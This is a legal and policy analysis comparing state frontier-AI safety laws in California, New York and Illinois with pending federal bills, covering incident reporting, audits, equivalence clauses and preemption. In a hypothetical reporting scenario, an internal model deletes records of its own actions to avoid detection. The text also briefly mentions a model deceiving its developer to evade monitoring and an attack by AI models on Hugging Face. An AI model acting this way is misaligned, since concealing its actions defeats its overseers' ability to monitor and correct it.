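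Illinois went further than California on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of S.B. 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor sees unredacted documents, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

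| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Filing before development | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years, and a share of costs | Disclosure statement, renewed every year, and a share of costs |
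| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Mandatory independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Of the three laws, only S.B. 53 is in force on 4 December 2026.

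### Is any of them a license to train?

None of the three laws requires a license to train. California requires no filing before training starts. New York and Illinois require a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs before it develops a frontier model in the state. Each state's agency can require more information in the statement, but neither act gives officials grounds to refuse a complete one, so the filing is a notification.

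The penalty for not filing is also small for a company with revenue above $500 million. Each state can charge $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid costs.

Each statute also adds its duties to those under other laws, so a developer that complies with it still needs its air permit. California does override city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois lets only the state regulate frontier models. These clauses probably don't stop a county from refusing a data center because of its noise or water use, since that is land-use regulation.

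California's S.B. 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A developer working on a classified project might rely on that exception, but only for the particular duty that conflicts with the contract.

### How the equivalence clauses work

In *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, the law firm Morrison Foerster compared the three clauses and found the same basic procedure in each.

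1. The state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
2. The developer files a declaration that it intends to comply with the federal standard instead of the state rule.
3. While the developer meets the federal standard, the state treats it as complying with the state rule.
4. If the developer falls short of the federal standard, it has violated state law.

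A developer can withdraw its declaration and go back to the ordinary state rules. California and New York must revoke a designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies, and Illinois must update its website.

In California and New York, compliance with a federal standard can replace only the duties in the state law's section on incident reporting. A developer that used this option in both states would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports and send both states its quarterly summaries. It would also have to send New York copies of its federal incident reports at the same time as it sends them to the federal agency.

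In Illinois, federal compliance can count as compliance with the whole act. Morrison Foerster reads this as covering the safety framework, the audits and the incident reports. The wording might also cover the annual disclosure statement and its fee, but it excuses the developer only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. That standard might not include a comparable requirement, so a cautious developer would keep filing the statement and paying the fee.

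In return, Illinois requires much more of the federal standard. The standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act and require independent audits at least as strict as the act's. It must meet both of these conditions as well as the one on incident reporting, so a federal law with excellent incident reporting but no audits would not qualify in Illinois for any purpose, even incident reporting.

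Under the Illinois clause, compliance with a federal standard counts only after the state has designated the standard and the developer has filed its declaration. A federal breach becomes an Illinois violation only if the developer has filed that declaration. Some summaries make the clause sound more automatic than it is. The law firm Thompson Coburn, in *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, writes that compliance with substantially equivalent federal requirements satisfies Illinois law, and that missing a designated federal standard is itself a violation. Both statements leave out the declaration, and the first also leaves out the designation.

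The clauses could also make voluntary federal guidance binding. All three allow a state to designate a guidance document, which a federal agency may have no power to enforce. Once a developer declares that it will follow the guidance, the state attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This could matter because federal policy has so far favored voluntary measures, as Thompson Coburn notes.

### Has any state designated a federal standard?

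On 1 September 2026, Morrison Foerster still described designation as a future step and named no federal standard that had qualified. There is no sign that any standard was designated in the next three months. New York's and Illinois's acts had not yet taken effect, so only California had a clause in force.

States also have few federal standards to designate. The federal reviews under Executive Order 14409 cover models before release, so they are a poor match for incident-reporting rules. Bills such as the FRONTIER Act are pending in Congress, but a state can't designate a bill that hasn't become law.

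### A safety incident in March 2027

All three laws use nearly the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so if a foreign government secretly copied the weights, that alone would not trigger a report. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

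Suppose the hypothetical developer with the 200-megawatt site has finished its model and uses it internally to write code. On Monday 1 March 2027, engineers notice gaps in the monitoring logs. Nobody is in immediate danger, but by noon on Wednesday 3 March the engineers have good reason to believe that the model has been deleting records of its own actions to avoid detection, and that this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. An internal investigation confirms their belief on 10 March.

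Without a federal standard, the 72-hour reporting deadlines in New York and Illinois fall at noon on Saturday 6 March. New York requires one report and Illinois requires two, one to its emergency management agency and one to its attorney general.

California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a word the statute doesn't define. Route Fifty reads the law as requiring a report only once an incident has definitely occurred, which would make the deadline 25 March. A cautious lawyer would count from 3 March and file by 18 March, or send California the New York report on the Saturday.

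The reports are short and nearly identical. Each state asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened. The states' reporting systems also record whether the incident involved internal use. If someone had been in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have had to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. All three laws require disclosure to "an authority," so one call might satisfy all of them.

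Suppose Congress required developers to report such incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing one had occurred, but did not require audits. That deadline matches New York's and is stricter than California's, so both states could designate the federal law. Illinois could not, because the law lacks an audit requirement. If the federal deadline were 15 days instead, New York would have trouble calling it substantially equivalent, because it would be five times as long as the state's own.

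| Who gets a report, and by when | No federal law | Federal law, no state designates it | California and New York designate it | All three designate it (the law would need audits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | None | 6 March | 6 March | 6 March |
| California Office of Emergency Services | 18 to 25 March | 18 to 25 March | None | None |
| New York office | 6 March | 6 March | Copy of the federal report | Copy of the federal report |
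| Illinois emergency management agency | 6 March | 6 March | 6 March | None |
| Illinois attorney general | 6 March | 6 March | 6 March | None |
| Number of recipients | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

If California and New York both designated the federal standard, the developer would avoid only the report to California. It would then report to four recipients, the same number as before Congress acted.

The developer would also risk violating California law by missing the federal deadline. If it reported to the federal agency on 8 March, it would miss that deadline and so violate California law as well, even though California's own rule would have given it until at least 18 March. Before filing a declaration in California, a developer would have to weigh this lost time against the only benefit, which is having one fewer short report to file.

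California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027. That summary could omit incidents that developers reported only to a federal agency. New York's copying rule prevents this and requires only one email from the developer.

### Do the states accept one another's filings?

The three states do not recognize one another's filings. Their equivalence clauses cover federal laws, regulations and guidance, but not other states' laws. New York may forward an incident report to other government bodies, and California and Illinois may forward theirs to the federal government, but the developer must still file wherever else it is required to.

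A developer can still avoid much of the repeated work on published documents. All three laws require it to publish a framework on its own website, and it can use the same document for all three if that document meets the strictest requirement on each point. For example, the document would have to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, as New York requires, and include summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, as Illinois requires.

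A developer has less room to cut down on filings. By default, a large developer must send each of the three states a summary of internal-use risks every three months, for a total of twelve a year. California lets the developer set a different schedule, but New York must agree to any change. New York and Illinois require almost the same facts in their ownership statements, but one state requires renewal every two years and the other every year.

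### What does passing private verification earn in California?

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI systems. S.B. 813 covers independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems and models. CIO Dive reports that these organizations can assess compliance with state law, and that A.B. 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

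S.B. 813 is voluntary. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes a flexible framework under the state's Government Operations Agency that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Verifiers will need relevant expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website, the agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify them. A developer that wants a certified verifier in 2027 may therefore not find one.

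An earlier draft offered developers a larger reward. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, certification under that version might have protected developers from liability in civil suits over their certified models. Neither McNerney's office nor CIO Dive mentions this protection when describing the signed law.

Passing verification therefore seems to give a developer evidence, but not an exemption. No provision of S.B. 53 lets a private assessment replace a framework, a transparency report or an incident report, and a state agency can't designate a private certificate under a clause limited to federal standards. The assessment would still be useful because S.B. 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, and a developer accused of misstating its compliance can defend itself by showing that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.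 A favorable report would help with that defense, but the attorney general could disagree with it.

Verification could also help across state lines. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence but not to hold an Illinois registration. An auditor on California's registry could do the Illinois audit if it met the Illinois conditions, and its listing would be some evidence of competence. The developer would then not need to hire two firms, though California's assessment of the auditor would not bind Illinois.

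It is unclear how independent these verifiers can be. According to the article on McNerney's website, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and did the work with a model from the same family as those in the attack. Illinois's ban on financial interests doesn't make clear whether an auditor may accept that kind of help.

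### How much duplication would the clauses remove?

The main advantage of the equivalence clauses is that state legislatures would not have to vote again after Congress acted. Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses could reduce duplicated work and help the state laws survive in court by weakening the argument that Congress has implicitly preempted them. A developer would find it harder to claim that a state law obstructs a federal scheme if the state already accepts compliance with that scheme. But a state could hardly rely on the clause in its defense if an equivalent federal standard had existed for years and the state had not designated it. The clauses would no longer matter if Congress expressly preempted the state laws.

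State officials would decide how much relief developers got. California's and New York's agencies "may" designate a federal standard, so they can decline to. Illinois's agency "shall" designate standards that meet its conditions, which gives a developer a better argument in court, but the agency still judges whether a standard is substantially equivalent. None of the statutes defines that phrase, sets a deadline for a decision or gives developers a procedure for requesting one. California and New York also have to make the designation by regulation, which usually takes months of notice and comment, while Illinois only has to post it on the agency's website.

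This discretion is justified because a weak federal standard could make the state laws ineffective if any federal standard counted automatically. For example, federal guidance that merely encouraged developers to report incidents promptly would replace a 72-hour deadline. The states can reject such a standard, and even after accepting one, they can still penalize developers for breaching it.

In California and New York, though, the clauses cover only critical safety incident reports. These are a small part of the work, because incidents should be rare and the reports are short. Developers must still regularly produce frameworks, transparency reports and quarterly summaries. Even if all three states designated the same federal standard, a developer would still owe California and New York eight quarterly summaries a year in total.

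Illinois's clause could remove much more, because an annual audit is probably the most expensive duty in any of the three laws. But neither of the other two states requires an audit, so developers have no second audit to avoid until Congress requires one too. For now, the statutes' shared wording saves developers more work than the equivalence clauses do. That saving will last only as long as New York's regulators and the three legislatures keep the wording aligned.

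## What would the bills in Congress do to state and local requirements?

Congress could end the overlap between federal and state safety rules by overriding the state rules. It has not done so, and its members disagree about how much state law to override. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a permit to train frontier models and seems to leave state law in place. The FRONTIER Act would create no such permit but would stop states from adding rules on three subjects. Under either bill, a data center would almost certainly still need zoning and air permits.

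### A federal charter to build advanced AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House, S. 5493 in the Senate) would permanently prohibit one class of AI and require licenses for the class below it. Sanders and Casar's short summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the prohibited class as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The class also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

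The class below, advanced AI, covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Work on these systems would have to stop as soon as the bill became law, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so slow hiring would prolong it. The pause would cover the hypothetical company's model and many smaller ones.

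After the pause, a developer would go through three steps.

1. It would get a charter from the department. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need one.
2. It would submit a plan to the department before developing a model.
3. It would get the department's final approval before deploying the model to the public.

The charter is a license. The plan might be only a notification, since Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says companies would submit it and mentions approval only for deployment. The article also describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. The deception criterion, read literally, might cover ordinary chatbots, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how the department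 defined it.

The department could inspect powerful models before release and order dangerous ones disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide. Individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare that penalty to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and other assets involved in the violation.

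### What would a charter holder still owe a state?

The sponsors' summary doesn't mention state law, and the press coverage doesn't mention a preemption clause or a savings clause. The bill may still have one, since a summary can leave out such a clause. If it has neither, courts would apply the ordinary tests for implied preemption.

Siting approvals would easily pass those tests, for the same reason that Detroit's smoke code applied to federally licensed ships. The charter holder would still need air and water permits and a grid connection.

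State safety laws are more vulnerable to preemption. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life cycle, and courts infer from this kind of thorough regulation that Congress has taken over a field. A developer could cite *PG&E*, in which the Supreme Court held that federal law occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, and argue that the federal law would likewise preempt S.B. 53 and all other state laws on AI safety.

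California could reasonably reply that Sanders and Casar want to slow AI development, so a state that slowed it further would be hard to describe as an obstacle to their purpose. By contrast, Congress wanted the nuclear industry to grow when it opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, so a state that banned reactors as unsafe was working against a federal aim. This reply wouldn't defeat the argument that federal law occupies the whole field, but it would make a court less willing to accept that argument.

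The disclosure and reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois would probably stand. A state rule that could stop a training run the department had cleared would be more likely to be preempted. The developer could rely on *First Iowa*, where the Court refused to let a state veto a dam that Congress had told a federal commission to judge. The charter wouldn't protect its holder from most lawsuits if courts followed *Silkwood*.

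### The FRONTIER Act's three subjects

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), whose text is dated 22 July 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would not require a permit to train. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department and pay a fee before developing a frontier model, as in New York. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

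The bill would have Commerce license the people who check AI developers. Large developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years, would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate, which the bill defines as keeping a model's expected benefits above its catastrophic risk.

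A developer would not need permission to start a training run, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the run if the model's development presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, then a renewable final order lasting 90 days.

Section 9(b) contains the preemption rule. No state, city or county could adopt or enforce a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in any of these areas:

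- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risks, of its test results for those risks, and of related facts about its models;
- audits and other outside checks that relate to catastrophic risk;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

The clause on audits also covers state licensing. It applies to any requirement that a developer obtain a certification, a registration or "other approval" in connection with training or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. A state could not create its own training license based on catastrophic risk, and a county could not refuse to zone a data center until the developer produced a safety certificate.

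### What does "new" mean?

The bill doesn't define "new," and the fate of the three existing state laws depends on it.

States would say that an obligation is new if a state imposes it after the federal act becomes law. S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act would all survive on that reading because they are already law. Developers would probably say that an obligation is new if it goes beyond what federal law requires. California could then enforce S.B. 53 only where it repeats the federal act, and Illinois would lose any part of its audit rule that went further.

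Developers could argue that the word "enforce" extends the ban to existing laws, since Congress could have stopped future laws just by barring states from adopting them. But the word also has a purpose if the ban covers only future laws, as the states read it, because a state might adopt a rule in defiance of the ban and try to apply it. The states' reading fits ordinary English better, but a court could still reject it because the bill ties many other provisions to its date of enactment and Section 9(b) has no such reference.

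Even if the states won, they could add little to their current laws. Any further reporting requirements from New York's new office would be new obligations on either reading. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing one had occurred, as New York and Illinois do, and to have independent audits on terms very close to those of Illinois. The equivalence clauses would then have a federal law to apply to for the first time, and all three states might be able to designate it. Developers would have to report more to the federal agency than the states now require, because theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

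Section 9 has no effective date of its own, so it would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, then from that day states could not adopt new audit rules, but no developer would need a federal audit until March 2028. If courts also accepted the developers' reading of "new," Illinois might be unable to enforce parts of its own audit rule when it starts in January 2028, two months before the federal one.

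### Whom the act covers, and what it leaves to the states

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would block state incident-reporting requirements for more developers than it would require to report. Only frontier developers, who train models using more than 10^26 operations, would have to report incidents to the Commerce Department. Section 9 defines an AI developer as almost any entity that builds, trains or owns a model, and the third subject on which it preempts state law covers incidents involving any AI model. A state therefore could not pass a law requiring the developer of a smaller model to report a loss of control, even though the developer would not have to report it to a federal agency either. The other two subjects are probably narrower because they depend on catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by reference to frontier models.

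The exceptions leave states free to do four things:

- pass generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers;
- regulate the companies and people who use AI systems, as long as the rules put no obligations on developers about training or release;
- protect minors from harm caused by AI systems;
- decide how state governments buy and use AI.

Zoning rules don't need an exception from Section 9(b), because the section covers only requirements for disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. It wouldn't apply to a county's limits on turbine noise or to a county moratorium on data centers, even one that applies only to data centers.

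The exception for generally applicable laws is harder to apply. Suppose a state required every company that stores software capable of causing mass casualties to pass a yearly security audit. The law wouldn't mention AI, but frontier developers might be nearly the only companies it covered. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) discusses earlier proposals that used the phrase "generally applicable." It says the phrase's meaning may stay unclear for years, until courts have ruled on a variety of state laws.

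Ordinary lawsuits should fit within this exception because negligence law applies to everyone and doesn't target AI developers. The exception matters because Section 9(b) uses the word "requirements," which the Supreme Court in *Riegel* read to include the duties behind an injury suit. A separate section of the bill does displace state law for licensed verifiers. They would be immune from suit over catastrophic harm from a model they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The developer would get no such immunity.

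States would also get a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and audit findings, and could sue for federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. States have a similar role in enforcing federal food labeling rules.

### The three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act

In June, before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page text was a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

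Under the draft, states could still regulate the use of AI within their borders but could no longer legislate on how companies build it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. Both the limit on states and the developers' duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

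The dispute over the draft is partly about whether rules on building AI models can be separated from rules on using them. Suppose a state required the maker of hiring software to test its model for racial bias before selling it to employers. The state would call this a rule about hiring, but the developer would call it a rule about building a model, since it has to run the tests, and perhaps retrain the model, before any employer uses it. The draft's definition of AI doesn't narrow the freeze either. The text on the U.S. House of Representatives website includes any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data sets, which describes a spam filter as well as a frontier model.

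Supporters and critics seem to disagree about what the draft would leave to the states. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, who praised the draft for setting one standard for how companies develop models while leaving states able to protect children. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, objected to preempting state authority over both the development and the "implementation" of AI. The sponsors could answer that the draft leaves implementation to the states. Shuler might reply that employers buy finished systems, so a state that can't regulate their design can do little to protect workers.

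Obernolte's June draft would have frozen a wide range of state rules for three years. His July bill covers only three subjects, but its preemption clause has no expiry date. A state legislator who wanted to regulate frontier models might reasonably prefer the June draft, because it would return the whole subject to the states after three years. If Congress also let the federal duties expire, state law would again be the only binding safety law.

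### A floor, and who measures it

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published an outline that takes the opposite approach to Obernolte's bill. It proposes floor preemption, so a state could keep a law that was "more protective." If the federal deadline for incident reports were 72 hours, it would override California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours.

Congress has given different bodies the job of deciding which state laws are more protective. The medical privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act let state privacy law stand where it is "more stringent" than the federal rule. No official has to certify this in advance, so judges settle disputes. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers privacy at banks, lets states give consumers greater protection "as determined by" a federal agency, now the Consumer Financial Protection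 Bureau.

If a bill based on Trahan's outline didn't say who decides whether a state rule is allowed, courts would decide, one lawsuit at a time. A developer would have to comply with the rule or risk penalties while it waited for a ruling. If the bill gave the decision to the Commerce Department, developers could get answers sooner. But the commerce secretary works for the president, and the current president has ordered the department to list "onerous" state AI laws. Letting the department decide could turn the federal floor into something close to a ceiling without any change in the statute.

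The comparison can be difficult. A state might require an audit before each training run, while the federal law might require one every six months. The state rule would be stricter about timing, but if it also accepted less qualified auditors, it would be less protective in that respect. Whether it counted as more protective would then depend on whether the judge compared the rules point by point or as a whole. A developer might also argue that a rule isn't protective at all if it delays safety improvements.

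### The Senate's draft and two other texts

Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have worked on a bipartisan draft AI bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a September Reuters report that the draft would override state AI laws, let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable precautions, which courts usually enforce after someone has been harmed.

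A power to block models is weaker than a permit requirement. If the government doesn't act, the developer may proceed even though no official has found its model safe. A state rule therefore wouldn't contradict any federal decision, and the states would lose their authority only because of the express override. The breadth of that override would also determine whether injured people could still sue under state law.

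Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft in March that would override much less state law. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains that the draft would preempt state rules only to the extent that they conflict with it. Courts would do nearly the same if the bill didn't mention preemption. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have an outline rather than a draft bill, so its effect on the states would depend on how they worded the bill.

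### One audit rule under seven proposals

Suppose each proposal became law in 2027 and a state adopted a new rule in 2028. The rule would bar developers from beginning a training run above 10^26 operations in the state until an independent auditor had certified that their safety framework was adequate. The table shows whether the state could enforce the rule under each proposal.

| Proposal | Latest known stage | Could the state enforce the audit rule? | Why |
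|---|---|---|---|
| No federal act | Current law | Yes, subject to constitutional challenges | No federal statute displaces it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee in both chambers | Probably, if the bill is silent on state law | The developer can obey both, but could argue that the state is vetoing a run the department cleared |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | No | Section 9 covers certification as a condition of training |
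| Trahan outline | Outline, November 2026 | Yes, if it is "more protective" | A judge or an agency would compare it with the federal minimum |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Not before 2030 | It regulates how companies build AI, which the freeze covers for three years |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Probably not | The draft would override state AI laws |
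| Blackburn draft | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Probably | The draft displaces only conflicting state rules |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline | Outline | Depends on the bill's wording | An outline has no operative preemption clause |

The FRONTIER Act would remove the state's rule without replacing it with an equivalent. Its audits would take place every year or every six months, so a developer could start and finish a 100-day run between two of them. A verifier could submit a supplemental report if it learned of new dangers between audits, but the developer wouldn't have to wait for one before starting the run.

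If the state had adopted the same rule in 2026, the result under the FRONTIER Act would depend on the meaning of "new." Under any of these proposals, the state could also write its rule differently. For example, it could require every data center above 100 megawatts to pass a fire-safety inspection before opening. That would delay the same run at the same site, and none of the preemption clauses seems aimed at it.

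### One national rule, or room for the states?

Houchin argued for a national rule because she thought the United States could lose its competition with China if companies had to follow fifty different state laws. A better argument is that one state's legislature could set the rule for the whole country, with no say from voters in the other 49 states. A company trains a model once and then sells it everywhere, so this would happen if a state required an audit before training and could apply that requirement to companies that merely sell there. Repeated audits also increase the risk of theft, because a spy could steal the model's weights through any auditor who has access to the company's systems.

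Opponents can answer that the patchwork is still mostly a prediction. Three states have frontier safety laws, and their wording is so similar that the overlap adds little more than some extra filings for developers. Those filings are a weak reason to permanently bar states from regulating the subject. This answer is good for now, but it weakens with each state that passes its own version.

The case for state authority rests on Congress's inaction. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that state lawmakers had served as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. The FRONTIER Act supports his point because it would adopt rules that states wrote first. It defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as the three state laws do, and its audit rules closely follow those of Illinois.

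Supporters of a national rule could accept all of that and say that the states have done their part. Once legislators agree on what works, a single national rule costs less to follow, and federal agencies have classified information about weapons and foreign spies that state offices lack. But nobody yet knows what works, since two of the three state laws haven't taken effect. A permanent ban on new state rules would end the experiment before it produced results. That is a reason to prefer an expiry date like the one in the June draft.

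The strength of each case also depends on the subject. A national rule makes the most sense for anything that must happen before training, because the run happens once and a single state could delay it for everyone. The case for one is weakest for incident reports, since a developer can send the same report to a second recipient with one more email. The FRONTIER Act treats these subjects alike. A bill could instead reserve approvals before training to the federal government and let states ask for any reports they want.

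### What happens in January 2027?

None of these proposals is law. The bills among them, and the pending bill for a moratorium on data centers, lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If members reintroduced them, the bills would get new numbers and committees would start over. The discussion drafts, the outlines and Anthropic's draft bill have no formal status, so they do not lapse, and members can introduce them at any time.

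In September, when Gold (2026) described the Senate talks in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, they seemed the most likely route to a law this year, but the negotiators already disagreed over how far to go. Passage in the few weeks left looks unlikely. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill in a personal capacity, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' worries, told Roll Call that it wanted a more measured approach.

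Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, so the next House bill will probably look more like Trahan's, which sets a federal minimum that states can exceed, than Obernolte's, which limits what states can require. But President Trump wants to displace state AI laws, and Democrats would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Until one side concedes, a developer should plan on complying with state law.

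## Does one federal agency's clearance bind the others?

One federal agency's clearance ordinarily doesn't bind the others, because each enforces its own statutes. A developer could therefore need clearance from several federal agencies even if Congress displaced every state rule on frontier AI. For example, in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models whose safeguards the government had helped test weeks earlier.

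### Separate statutes, separate answers

El Paso Natural Gas bought another pipeline company in the 1950s, and the Justice Department sued under the antitrust laws. The Federal Power Commission approved the merger in 1959 while that suit was pending. In *California v. Federal Power Commission* (1962), the Supreme Court held that the approval did not exempt the merger from antitrust law, and in 1964 it ordered El Paso to give up the company.

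Congress can make one agency's approval conclusive, and courts occasionally infer that it has. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors brought an antitrust suit over the way banks sold newly issued shares. The Supreme Court rejected the suit because the securities regulator already supervised those sales closely, and antitrust judges could easily have punished conduct the regulator allowed. No federal agency supervises AI models that closely, so a developer would have little basis for the same argument today.

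An official's informal assurance offers even less protection. In *Federal Crop Insurance v. Merrill* (1947), the government's local agents had told an Idaho farmer that his wheat qualified for federal insurance, but the regulations excluded most of it. After a drought destroyed the crop, the Court let the government refuse to pay.

A president can order agencies to consult one another before they act, but he can't waive a statute that one of them enforces.

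### Executive Order 14409, step by step

According to The Next Web, the first draft of President Trump's order proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release, and he cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared the order would weaken America's lead in AI. The order he signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on voluntary participation, with the process set out in Section 3.

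1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models," after consulting other officials.
2. A developer may ask whether a model still under development meets that designation.
3. The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners."
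4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public might wait considerably longer. The order does not direct the government to pass or fail a model, so when the period ends, the developer has no certificate to show another agency.

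Section 3(c) provides only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license to develop or release a model. Agencies keep the powers they hold under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also denies private parties any right to enforce the order in court, so if Commerce restricted a model after a completed review, the developer could not defend itself by citing Section 3(c).

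Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work under Section 3. Commerce has only a consulting role, through the head of its standards institute, but it acted against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but an official told Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the administration didn't have to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified. Officials went through the text with selected companies the next day. What outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. By their account:

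- The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk."
- It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run.
- Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions.
- The models stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them.
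- Officials from various parts of the administration conduct the review, rather than a single agency.

A joint review could help a developer by bringing out objections from several agencies at once. But none of the reported terms commits the participating agencies to the same result, and agencies outside the review would have no reason to consider anything settled by it.

The framework would also limit employees' access to a model during the review, though the sources don't make clear whose employees. Nolan takes the limit to mean that the developer's own staff might lose some access. If so, the review would affect development as well as release, since engineers can't easily improve a model they can't use.

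### Anthropic and OpenAI in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before any of this framework existed. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

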